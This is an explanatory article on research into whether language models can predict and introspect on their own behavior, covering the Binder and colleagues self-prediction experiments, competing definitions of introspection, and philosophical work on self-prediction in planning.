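# Language models predicting and describing their own behavior

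## Asking a language model what it would do

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether these models can correctly predict their own answers to questions they have not yet been asked, or correctly describe habits they picked up in training without being told about them. If such reports were reliable, people could ask a system how it would act in an unusual situation instead of setting the situation up. But a model can be right about itself for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge, and researchers design these experiments mostly to rule out those reasons.

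### A question about the next number

In an example from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), researchers falsely tell a model that it has already answered which number comes next after 5 2 2 8 9, and ask whether its answer was even or odd. Other versions of the prompt begin with "Suppose you were asked" instead. In a separate conversation, the researchers give the same model only the sequence, and it produces a number. If the model said "even" and the number is 4, its prediction was correct.

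A model's prompt is the text it receives. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) determine a probability for every token that could come next. Repeating this step produces a whole answer. The weights therefore determine the model's policy, which is the rule that gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for each prompt $x$. The model's response to the bare sequence is its object-level behavior. The question about evenness is a hypothetical question, and the model's reply to it is a self-prediction.

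A policy supplies only probabilities, and the sampling temperature controls how an output is drawn from them. If the model's raw score for a token is $z$, the chance of drawing that token at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{z/T}$. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities. Higher temperatures flatten them, so unlikely tokens turn up more often, and at temperature 0 the most probable token is always chosen. Binder and colleagues recorded most object-level behavior at temperature 0, where a forecast is either right or wrong.

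At temperature 1 the thing to forecast is a distribution. Suppose, to use their illustration, that a model asked for an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When the hypothetical question asks for the second character of its answer, the model ought to put 70% on "a", since both "cat" and "bat" have one there. In general, the correct probability for a value $v$ of some property $f$ is the policy's total over all the outputs with that value:

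$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, f(y)=v} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Models without special training refused about half of Binder and colleagues' hypothetical questions, which is one reason the researchers fine-tuned them. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here each example pairs a hypothetical question with the true property of the answer that the model gave. For the Llama model, whose weights Meta publishes, the researchers used low-rank adaptation. This method leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. The matrices $B$, which has only $r$ columns, and $A$, which has only $r$ rows, are together called the adapter. With $r = 32$, the value in these experiments, a matrix of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns needs about 524,000 adjustable numbers instead of 67 million. The researchers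 also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT models, but OpenAI does not disclose its method. Any fine-tuning changes the policy, so a model trained in self-prediction no longer behaves exactly like the model that supplied the training answers, and researchers have to record its object-level behavior again before they score it.

### Why a property, why a baseline, why a second model

Asking a model for the number itself would be too easy. Given the question "What would your output be, given this sequence?", the model could ignore the question and continue the sequence. Its reply would then match its object-level behavior, but this would only show that the same weights produce the same output twice. If the model is asked whether the number would be even or odd, it has to output "even" instead of "4", so a model that is consistently right must have some way of getting from the sequence to the parity of its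 own answer. Binder and colleagues also did not let the models reason in writing before replying. A model that can first write "4" and then "so, even" is reading its own text, as anyone else could.

A model might predict its own behavior through self-simulation, in which it internally computes the answer it would give and then identifies a property of that answer, without writing the answer out. Binder and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that starts "Near the summits of Mount". The model would compute "Fuji" in one layer and the second character, "u", some layers later. They offer this as a hypothesis, since their evidence is only behavioral.

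The baseline for judging a model's self-predictions is the frequency of its most common answer. Suppose a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time. A forecaster that always answers "even" scores 80% without looking at the sequence, so 50% is too low a baseline even though there are only two possible answers. Binder and colleagues count any self-prediction that doesn't beat the most common answer's frequency as a failure. This baseline depends on the property being predicted. For the second character of a word, where many letters are possible, it can be far below 80%, so an accuracy that would be poor for predicting even or odd may be respectable there.

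Beating the baseline is still weak evidence that a model is drawing on access to itself, because anyone could work out some facts about its output. For example, a model can correctly predict that the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 will be 6 just by doing the arithmetic. Number sequences can have the same problem. Almost any model will continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and almost any model could predict that another would do so.

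Researchers use a second model to test whether a model's accuracy in predicting itself is evidence of privileged access, meaning information a system has about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and records lacks. They give the second model the same hypothetical questions and the same record of the first model's answers, and have it predict the first model's behavior, which is called cross-prediction. If the second model does equally well, the first one's accuracy is no evidence of privileged access. The comparison is informative only where the two models behave differently, as they might when continuing a sequence with no obvious pattern, such as 5 2 2 8 9. It also has to run in both directions, because a more capable model may predict better simply because it is more capable. The experiments in which models learn to predict their own answers depend on this design.

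*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used an earlier form of this design. It trained models to estimate, before giving any answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, the researchers drew 30 answers at temperature 1 and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions their largest model scored 0.864, which is roughly the chance that a question it could answer got a higher estimate than one it could not (guessing gives 0.5). Because the model might just have learned how hard questions are in general, they also compared two models with the same architecture and about the same ability, but different training text, on the questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave slightly higher estimates on the questions that only it got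 right. Model A's average estimate was 0.463 on its own 650 questions and 0.408 on B's 826, while model B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. In a further test, they trained each model to predict the other's results as well as its own. Model B predicted its own results better than model A did (0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's results equally well. The task is also limited because whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, unlike whether a number is even, which depends only on the number.

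### Other ways to be right about oneself

Without such a comparison, a correct self-description is weak evidence. Sometimes the description comes from text the model was given. When a model correctly identifies itself as GPT-4o from OpenAI, for example, the likely source is its fine-tuning data or its prompt. Binder and colleagues discuss a less clear case, the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If training included many corrections of the model's sums, another model with access to those corrections could conclude the same. If it included none, the same statement might rest on something internal. Training data also contains a lot of text about the weaknesses of AI systems, which a model can repeat about itself and often be right.

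The wording of the prompt can also influence what a model reports about itself. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated a test by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had proposed to count an accurate self-report as introspection if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Four models from OpenAI and Google had to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The researchers varied the actual temperature from 0 to 2, but the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence. In a second test, models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences and those of other models. Their accuracy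 was no better than chance, and no higher for their own sentences. The models seem to have based their reports on general information about what high-temperature text looks like, which they applied to the kind of text the prompt had requested.

A language model's report about itself may be only a plausible guess, and people guess about themselves too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The right-most pair was chosen almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody named position as a reason, and virtually everybody denied its influence when asked. In another study, readers reported that a passage had heightened a story's emotional effect when it had made no measurable difference. Readers whose copy lacked the passage predicted the same effect, so their role was roughly that of the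 second model in cross-prediction. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that such reports come from everyday theories about causes, which are sometimes correct by accident. They conceded that some shoppers may only have wanted to avoid looking silly, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical reading of the stocking study mistakes the proper target of introspection.

### Three definitions of introspection

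Researchers agree that a lucky guess is not introspection. They disagree about what else a self-report needs.

Binder and colleagues say that a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. Under this definition, introspection is knowledge that no one could derive from the training data, whatever the mechanism. In their experiments, they give the second model examples of the first model's behavior instead of the first model's training data, and they assume that this is roughly equivalent.

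Song and colleagues define introspection as any process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. They want to exclude cases such as a person who wakes up, reads the thermometer an experimenter used on them while they slept, and correctly reports a fever.

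Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a model's report to count as introspection. The report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, and the model must produce it through representations of its own representations. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some internal state passed a threshold could be perfectly accurate but on their view would still fail the second condition.

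Suppose a model predicts the parity of its next number more accurately than any other model trained on its past outputs. Binder and colleagues would call this introspection, but Singh and colleagues would not, because the model may just be running its ordinary computation and reporting the result. They describe Binder and colleagues' findings the same way, as privileged access that doesn't meet the second condition.

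Under Song and colleagues' definition, whether a self-prediction qualifies depends on what the third party may do. An outsider who can run the model can feed it the sequence and look at the number it produces. This takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question, and at temperature 0 it is close to perfectly reliable. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one could simply run the model. A strict reading of the definition therefore excludes all self-predictions of this kind, yet Song and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence of privileged self-access. The definition seems to fit better where an outsider would need a computationally intensive probe of the model's internals, which is the sort of case they give as a clear instance.

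Part of the dispute is over how much the word "introspection" should imply. Singh and colleagues criticize the idea that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states, but they do not attribute that idea to the researchers whose experiments they re-examine. A model could make correct and usable forecasts by simulating itself, without any such capacity, and that may be enough for a system that has to plan around its own future behavior.

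## What a model of oneself must do to support planning

A planner chooses among actions by comparing what each would lead to. For this it needs a predictive model, which takes a situation and a possible action and gives the likely results. If $P(o \mid s, a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $U(o)$ is how much the planner values that outcome, the expected value of the action is

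$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid s, a)\, U(o)$$

and the planner takes the action with the highest value. Someone who carries an umbrella because the sky looks dark is doing this informally.

In *Anticipatory Systems*, the theoretical biologist Rosen (2012) called a system anticipatory if its present changes depend on future circumstances. Scientists had refused to study anticipation because, taken literally, it would put effects before their causes. Rosen's solution was a system with an internal predictive model of itself, its environment or both. Such a system responds to a forecast, which already exists, and does so even if the forecast is wrong. He argued that much of biology works this way, from the molecular level up.

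Many planners only need to model their surroundings. The person with the umbrella has to predict the rain, and very little about himself. But sometimes the value of acting now depends on what the planner will do later, and then the planner is one of the things it has to predict. If action $a$ leads to situation $s_a$, where the planner will take some further action $b$, then

$$V(a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s_a)\, U(a, b)$$

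where $\pi$ is the planner's own policy. Chess programs typically skip this forecast and assume that their later moves will be the best ones available. The shortcut is safe as long as the planner really will choose the best action when the time comes.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) offer a theorem to the effect that any successful controller must contain a model. They focus mainly on controllers that act before anything goes wrong. For example, when icy air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin register the cold, and the animal produces more heat before its blood cools.

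In their setup, events $s$ occur in a system with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds with an action $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes $H(Z)$ as small as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a function $r = h(s)$, so that it always responds to the same event with the same action.

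The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event with two actions that have different outcomes. Shifting a little probability toward the action whose outcome is already more common would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, which is impossible if the regulator is already optimal. So all the actions it uses for a given event must have the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy.

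"Model" in the title means only the function $h$. The proof doesn't require the regulator to contain a representation that it could consult or run forward in time, so a fixed table of responses would qualify. The function can even be constant. If one action works equally well for every event, a regulator that always takes that action counts as a model of the system, although its behavior carries no information about the system. Conant and Ashby also concede that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a control tower that made every plane crash would produce outcomes with zero entropy.

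The theorem is even less useful for understanding self-models. The events $s$ belong to the rest of the system, so they include the regulator's own later actions only if someone describes the problem that way. An argument that a planner should predict itself has to rest on decisions in which the planner would do worse without such predictions.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have a standard example of such a decision. Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) published the original in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a variant in 1986. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a graduate student's paper before a job talk. If he agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else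 and a second-rate offer. If he agrees and then doesn't write it, the student will get no offer.

Suppose these results are worth 10, 4 and 0. If the professor would write the review with probability $p$, accepting has an expected value of $10p$, so he should accept only if $p$ is greater than 0.4. Suppose also that his colleagues write 60% of the reviews they agree to, while he writes 20%. If he uses his colleagues' rate, he calculates an expected value of 6 and accepts. The true expected value is 2, which is less than the 4 he would have got by declining.

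The economist Robert Strotz analyzed a similar problem in 1955, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He showed that people who discount the future at anything other than a constant rate tend to abandon their own plans. Suppose a person counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value, and a task has a downside of 6 on the day she does it and a benefit of 10 the day after. A week ahead, the task looks worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 6) = 2$, so she plans to do it. On the day itself it looks worth $-6 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = -1$, and she puts it off. Strotz distinguished people who fail to foresee such reversals from people who do. Those who foresee them can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

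Deciding whether to bind oneself also requires a correct forecast of one's own behavior. Suppose the professor could pay 4 for an arrangement that makes him write 90% of the time, such as a deposit that he forfeits if he misses the deadline. Accepting with the deposit is then worth $9 - 4 = 5$, which beats declining. But if he believes his colleagues' 60% applies to him, he expects accepting without the deposit to be worth 6, so he sees no need for one.

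Some philosophers, known as possibilists, hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over his life. The professor can accept and write, so they think he ought to accept. Actualists think that what he would do also matters, and that he ought to decline if he would not write. Both sides can agree on what he would do, but they disagree about whether a predictable failing that is up to him can change what he ought to do. If he would fail because he couldn't understand the paper, he would not be able to accept and write, and possibilists would have no reason to tell him to accept.

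Some positions fall in between. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against a blanket ban on self-prediction, but also argues that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some force for people who fall short of them. Timmerman describes a view with a separate practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. In this practical sense, a person sometimes ought to do something wrong now to prevent a worse wrong later. A planner has to answer the practical question. Even if the professor ought to accept and write, accepting is still worth only 2 to the student on average.

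### Four requirements

The professor's case suggests that a self-model must meet four requirements to support planning. It must be specific to oneself, depend on the situation, change as one's behavior changes and influence one's choices. This list is the reference's own, not an established definition. A functional self-model is an internal representation of one's own behavior that meets all four requirements.

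The professor's mistake over his colleagues' rate shows why the model must be specific to the planner. The information in it can still be public. The professor could get his 20% from department records that anyone can read, and it would serve him just as well, so planning doesn't require privileged access. A language model's self-predictions may be good enough to plan with even if a second model can predict its behavior just as well.

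Self-predictions don't have to be very precise. A professor who believes he writes 5% of his reviews and one who believes he writes 35% will both decline. Small errors near the threshold also do little harm. If a professor's true rate is 38% and he thinks it is 42%, he wrongly accepts but loses only 0.2.

An accurate average can still lead to poor decisions if behavior varies between situations. Suppose one request in six comes in summer, when the professor writes 70% of the time, and the rest come during term, when he writes 10% of the time. If he goes by his overall rate of 20%, he will decline everything and get 4 per request. If he can tell the two situations apart, he will accept in summer and decline in term, for an average of $\tfrac{1}{6}(7) + \tfrac{5}{6}(4) = 4.5$.

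Behavior also changes over time. If the professor finds a co-reviewer and his rate rises to 70% all year, but his estimate stays at 20%, he will lose 3 on every request he declines. In a preface to the second edition of Rosen's book, his daughter Judith Rosen points out that you can't tell from a model alone that the thing it describes has changed. Her example is perennials from places without hard winters, which garden shops in western New York sell as annuals. The native plants start to go dormant in August as the days shorten, while the imported ones keep blooming until the first freeze kills them. Language models face a version of this problem because fine-tuning changes the behavior they have to predict.

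Finally, the process that makes the decision has to use the estimate. The professor might correctly say that he writes one review in five, yet go on accepting requests. Asking him about himself would not expose this failure. Detecting it, in him or in a language model, requires tests in which a self-prediction should change a decision. Good choices alone don't prove that there is a self-model, though. A professor who has learned from bad experiences to refuse every request will also get 4, without predicting anything. Offering him the deposit would reveal the difference, because he can't work out what it is worth from a habit of refusing.

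### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far the professor's rate has been a fact that he could look up. But if he expects to write the review he may relax, and if he expects to fail he may set himself reminders. Suppose that when his forecast is $q$, he writes at the rate

$$f(q) = 0.8 - 0.5q$$

A forecast is accurate only if $q = f(q)$, which gives $1.5q = 0.8$, or $q \approx 0.53$. If he forecasts 0.8, he will write 40% of the time. If he then corrects his forecast to 0.4, he will write 60% of the time. Further corrections move his forecast to 0.6, 0.5 and then 0.55, and each correction halves the distance to 0.53.

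The accurate forecast may not produce the best behavior. If the professor were sure he would fail, he would write 80% of the time, and accepting would be worth 8. But a professor who was sure he would fail would decline the request.

Correcting a forecast step by step doesn't always work. With $f(q) = 1 - q$, the only accurate forecast is 0.5, but someone who starts at 0.8 will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. If $f$ is continuous, at least one accurate forecast must exist, because a continuous curve that stays between 0 and 1 has to meet the line $y = q$ somewhere. If $f$ jumps, there may be none. For example, a professor who writes the review whenever the forecast is below one half, and only then, will falsify every forecast he knows about, though an observer who didn't tell him the forecast could still predict him. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the general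 claim that full information about a free agent and her situation is not always enough to predict her, even if she chooses without any randomness.

There can also be more than one accurate forecast. If the professor writes 90% of the time when he expects to write at least half the time, and 10% of the time otherwise, then forecasts of 90% and 10% are both accurate, and he can't use his past record to choose between them.

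Researchers can avoid these effects by separating the forecast from the behavior, as Binder and colleagues did by eliciting each in its own conversation, but a planner that acts on its own forecasts doesn't have that separation.

### Predicting a choice while making it

The problem seems worst when a person forecasts a choice she is making right now. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. He and fellow philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argue that a person should not assign any probabilities to her options while she is deliberating.

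Both rely on measuring degrees of belief in the usual way, by asking what bets a person would accept. Someone who thinks a horse has a 45% chance of winning should pay up to 45 cents for a bet that pays a dollar. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument that this method fails for one's own actions. Suppose an action is worth just under 4 units less than the alternative. A bet on that action that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, which more than makes up the difference, so the person should take the bet and do the action. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers the same odds, but its net gain of 2 is too small to make up the difference. Willingness to bet therefore depends on the size of the gain rather than the odds, so it doesn't reveal a probability.

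Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that someone who prefers one option to another would pay up to the full stake for a bet that she will choose it, since she can choose it and collect. If bets measure belief, she must be certain that she will choose it. Levi also holds that an option someone is certain not to take is not really an option. The worse option is therefore no longer available to her, and the rules of rational choice have nothing left to exclude. He calls probabilities for one's own choices a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he doesn't say they are incoherent.

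Rabinowicz instead takes the failure of the bets to show that betting is a poor measure of belief in these cases. A person may have good evidence about what she will choose, and starting to deliberate gives her no reason to disregard it. The evidence may even help her, because she can spend less time on an unattractive option she is unlikely to take. He adds that such probabilities can explain why some deliberations never settle. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in and is waiting for him there. The more he leans toward Damascus, the more likely it seems that Death is in Damascus, and the better the other city looks. His forecast swings back and forth, much as the forecast does with $f(q) = 1 - q$.

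Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, goes further in reply, arguing that beliefs about one's own decisions help cause deliberate action and are self-fulfilling. As a person comes to see one option as better, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and once she is certain, she has decided. Joyce agrees with Levi that the probability of an act must not count toward its value, because "I will probably do it, so I should" is bad reasoning. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, consider the dispute largely a matter of words, since the other side uses "intention" for what Joyce calls a belief. On either view, a person who is deliberating may set aside the evidence about what she is likely to choose.

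A decision differs from a forecast because it is based on reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what will happen. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which neuroscientists have put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and predicts that he will go, but he bases this prediction on their announcement and not on his reasons for walking.

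This argument mostly doesn't apply to Professor Procrastinate, because he is now deciding whether to accept, while the choice he has to predict is whether to write. Levi explicitly allows people to assign probabilities to their later choices, and Joyce lets people ignore evidence only about the choice they are currently deliberating about. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn seems to have considered extending the ban to future actions, but this would make it very hard to plan around one's own failings.

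The professor has to keep his forecast conditional on accepting. Suppose he would write with probability 0.2 if he accepted and 0 if he declined. If he also gives writing an overall probability of 0.1, he is implicitly giving accepting, the option he is considering, a probability of $0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5$. But he needs only the 0.2 to compare accepting with declining. Similarly, a language model answering a hypothetical question about whether its next number would be even is not choosing the number at that moment. The difficulty would return if the professor tried to settle now whether he will write, because he would then be deciding about the later choice as well as predicting it.

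### A robot that modeled its own body

A robot met the four requirements well before the experiments on language models. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged machine with eight motorized joints that started without a description of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It then chose a next movement for which the best candidates predicted different tilts, since the result would rule some of them out. After several rounds, it used the best remaining simulation to work out a way of walking, and then walked. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its self-model and found a different gait.

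The self-model was specific to the robot, because the robot inferred it from its own movements. It gave different predictions for different motor commands, it changed after the damage, and the robot used it to choose a gait. Forecasts posed no special problem, because making them didn't change the body they described. But the robot modeled only its body. It could predict where a series of motor commands would take it, but it had no model of the process that chose the commands. A language model would have to predict that process in itself to plan around its own later choices.

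## Models trained to predict their own answers

A language model acts by producing answers, so it would have to predict those answers to model its own choices, which the robot could not do. In October 2024, Binder and colleagues released the first paper to show that models can learn to predict some of their own answers better than other models can, and they published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Newer models have since replaced all four.

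### Training on one's own answers

The researchers first gave a model thousands of short prompts, recorded its answers and extracted one property from each answer. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the model answers "Togo". The training example pairs a hypothetical question about the second character of the response with the correct reply, "o", and doesn't include the word "Togo". They trained each model on about 30,000 such examples, using each example only once, which made the model less likely to memorize them.

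The training prompts came from six datasets. They asked a model to finish a sentence from Wikipedia, give the next item in a list of countries or colors, choose between two options in a dilemma about wealth or power, or answer a multiple-choice science question. The researchers tested on six other datasets, which contained sentences from stories, lists of animals, lists of English words, dilemmas about short-term gain and self-preservation, and exam questions. A model had to apply what it had learned about predicting the second character of its answer on lists of countries to lists of animals, for example, but it rarely had to predict a new kind of property, because the properties were largely the same in training and testing.

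On the test datasets, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. However, Binder and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong prediction, and untrained models refused about half the hypothetical questions. Some of the improvement therefore comes from models learning to answer at all, and the low starting scores don't show how well they could have predicted if they had answered.

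The averages also combine easy properties with hard ones. These are GPT-4o's scores on some of them:

| Property of the answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% |
| Fits a described stance, such as seeking wealth | 78.0% | 86.8% |
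| Is one of two named options | 77.5% | 92.3% |

Training more than doubled accuracy on the second character, which is much harder to guess than the yes-or-no properties, but it hardly improved accuracy on the third word. Accuracy falls steeply for properties further into the answer. Trained Llama got the first word right 67.3% of the time, the second 12.2% and the third 6.1%. To predict the third word by self-simulation, a model would have to work out the first two as well, without writing any of them down.

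### Bringing in a second model

For the comparison, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the answers Llama gave after it had been trained to predict itself. This gave GPT-4o a slight advantage, because its training examples came from the same model it had to predict, while Llama's came from an earlier version of itself. Both models trained on the same number and mix of examples.

Llama predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%, although GPT-4o was more capable. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Ability alone can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did. GPT-4 also predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o predicted GPT-4's. But GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points, and it had no advantage on new prompts from the six training datasets.

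Binder and colleagues tested whether more training examples would help GPT-4o predict Llama's answers. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% after 1,000 examples to 35.2% after 10,000, then levelled off, at 35.1% after 30,000. Compared with the 31.8% in the main comparison, this would reduce Llama's advantage from 17 points to about 13, which is still a large gap. More examples of the same kind would probably not close it, though a different kind of information about Llama might.

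### Forecasting probabilities

The training examples recorded only the most likely answer to each prompt. In the earlier illustration with "cat" (60%), "bear" (30%) and "bat" (10%), the training example for the second character would be "a", from "cat". A model that learned only this could put all its probability on "a", when the correct forecast is 70% for "a" and 30% for "e".

Binder and colleagues measured the models' forecasting error as the mean absolute deviation. They grouped properties by how often each one actually occurred, compared the average actual frequency in each group with the average forecast, and averaged the absolute differences. If the animal prompt were the only one, a forecast of 100% for "a" would be 30 points too high for that letter and 30 points too low for "e", for an error of 30. A forecast of 65% for "a" and 35% for "e" would have an error of 5.

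To measure the actual probabilities, the researchers sampled 20 answers at temperature 1 to each of 1,000 prompts. When the task was to predict the second character of Llama's next animal, the error was 23.0 for Llama before training, 21.3 for GPT-4o trained on Llama's answers, and 8.7 for Llama trained on its own answers. So training on single answers had also taught Llama to give roughly correct probabilities for the alternatives. Self-simulation would explain this, because a model that computes how likely each animal is and then converts the animals into second characters would get the probabilities without extra training.

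GPT-4o's self-predictions also had the lowest error on all four properties that the researchers examined. On questions about its ethical stance, its error fell from 45.6 to 6.9, compared with 42.4 for Llama predicting GPT-4o. But Llama's predictions of its own stance didn't improve with training. Their error was 24.8 before and 25.3 after, while GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama's stance was 19.5. The researchers also note that the models accurately predicted how often their second and third most likely outcomes would occur. GPT-4o's errors on those were 4.5 and 3.8, compared with 22.1 for the most likely outcome. The lower errors are not very surprising, because an outcome that rarely happens leaves less room for error.

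### Changing the behavior

If a language model predicts its own behavior from memorized facts, its predictions should go out of date when its behavior changes, as Professor Procrastinate's old estimate did when he found a co-reviewer. But if it computes them from its current policy, its predictions should change with its behavior.

Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions included. The fine-tuning also changed some of GPT-4o's answers to new prompts. On those prompts, its self-predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

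These averages again combine very different results. The test includes only prompts where the property changed, so a prediction about a yes-or-no property must match either the new behavior or the old one. A model that couldn't tell which was current would match each half the time. GPT-4o matched its new behavior on 76.0% of the questions about its ethical stance and on 66.4% of those about which options it would pick. The difference was smaller for the second character, where 33.8% of predictions matched the new behavior and 23.7% matched the old. The overall result barely changed when the researchers corrected for the possibility that the new behavior was more uniform and so easier to guess.

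GPT-4's predictions followed its new behavior even more closely, matching it 33.6% of the time and its old behavior 12.2% of the time. Llama's predictions also fit its new behavior better on average, but on questions about which options it would pick, they matched its old behavior 69.6% of the time.

A model can also lose the ability to predict itself if its behavior is changed too much, as happened when the researchers used more than 1,000 answers to change it. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple. A system that relied on its self-predictions might therefore need to be trained on them again after each round of other training.

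The experiment is weaker evidence of privileged access than the comparison with a second model, because no second model tried to predict GPT-4o's new behavior. Binder and colleagues call their evidence indirect. They argue that another model, given the same 1,000 answers, would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts. This weakness matters less for planning, because a planner needs a forecast that stays current, whether or not others could make it too.

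### Where self-prediction fails

All the successes involve short answers or the beginnings of longer ones. In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict what they would name the main character of a 500-word detective story, how many words they would use to explain photosynthesis, and whether their review of a film would be positive. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers suspect that these properties depend on more text than a model can simulate before writing it.

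Some short answers were just as hard to predict. One test showed a model a multiple-choice question with its own answer, and asked whether it would change the answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Most models again failed to beat that forecaster, even though users would have more reason to ask whether a model gives in to pushback than to ask about the second letter of an animal's name.

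The researchers also tested whether practice at predicting simple properties of its answers helps a model predict whether it would give in to pushback, whether someone's stated opinion had influenced its answer, and whether its answer to a question would be correct. They compared the self-trained GPT-4o with the original and with a version trained on similar tasks, with worked examples in the prompt but no self-prediction. This last version controlled for familiarity with the format. All three scored between 47% and 55%, and training in self-prediction made no significant difference.

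Training a model to predict its own answers also did little for its self-knowledge in general. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, the self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.48, the version trained on similar tasks 0.49 and the original 0.47. The one clear gain was in predicting its own next tokens, which is nearly the same task as the training. The score there rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

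A model that can predict itself should in principle be able to coordinate with a copy of itself. If two copies have to choose the same word without communicating, each could predict its own choice and assume the other will make the same one. On an existing OpenAI test of this ability, GPT-4o trained to predict its own answers scored 0 and the original GPT-4o scored −0.05, both poor results.

### Did the models only learn to ignore "if you were asked"?

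Several explanations of the main result don't require a model to have any access to itself. A model's answers might follow a simple rule, such as repeating the last item in a list. Binder and colleagues reply that a capable second model should then learn the rule from the examples and predict the answers just as well. The models might also have already known more about themselves, perhaps from text in their original training. But before self-prediction training, only GPT-4o did even slightly better than its baseline, although the refusals make this evidence less convincing.

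When Binder, Chua and colleagues presented *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* on the forum LessWrong, readers suggested other explanations for the results. The most persistent one concerned the hypothetical wording of the questions. Given the question "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the third letter of your response?", a model could ignore the first four words and find the third letter of the next country. This would need only ordinary two-step reasoning, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this account, fine-tuning taught the models to stop being confused by the hypothetical, and they learned nothing about themselves.

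Binder and colleagues agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter. They replied that the president's mother is the same whichever model answers, so any two capable models can find her, but there is no correct next country after Fiji. One model will output Togo and another Honduras, so a model that reliably gives the third letter of its own choice is reporting something that differs between models. They also said that self-simulation could be a fairly simple mechanism and still count as introspection under their definition.

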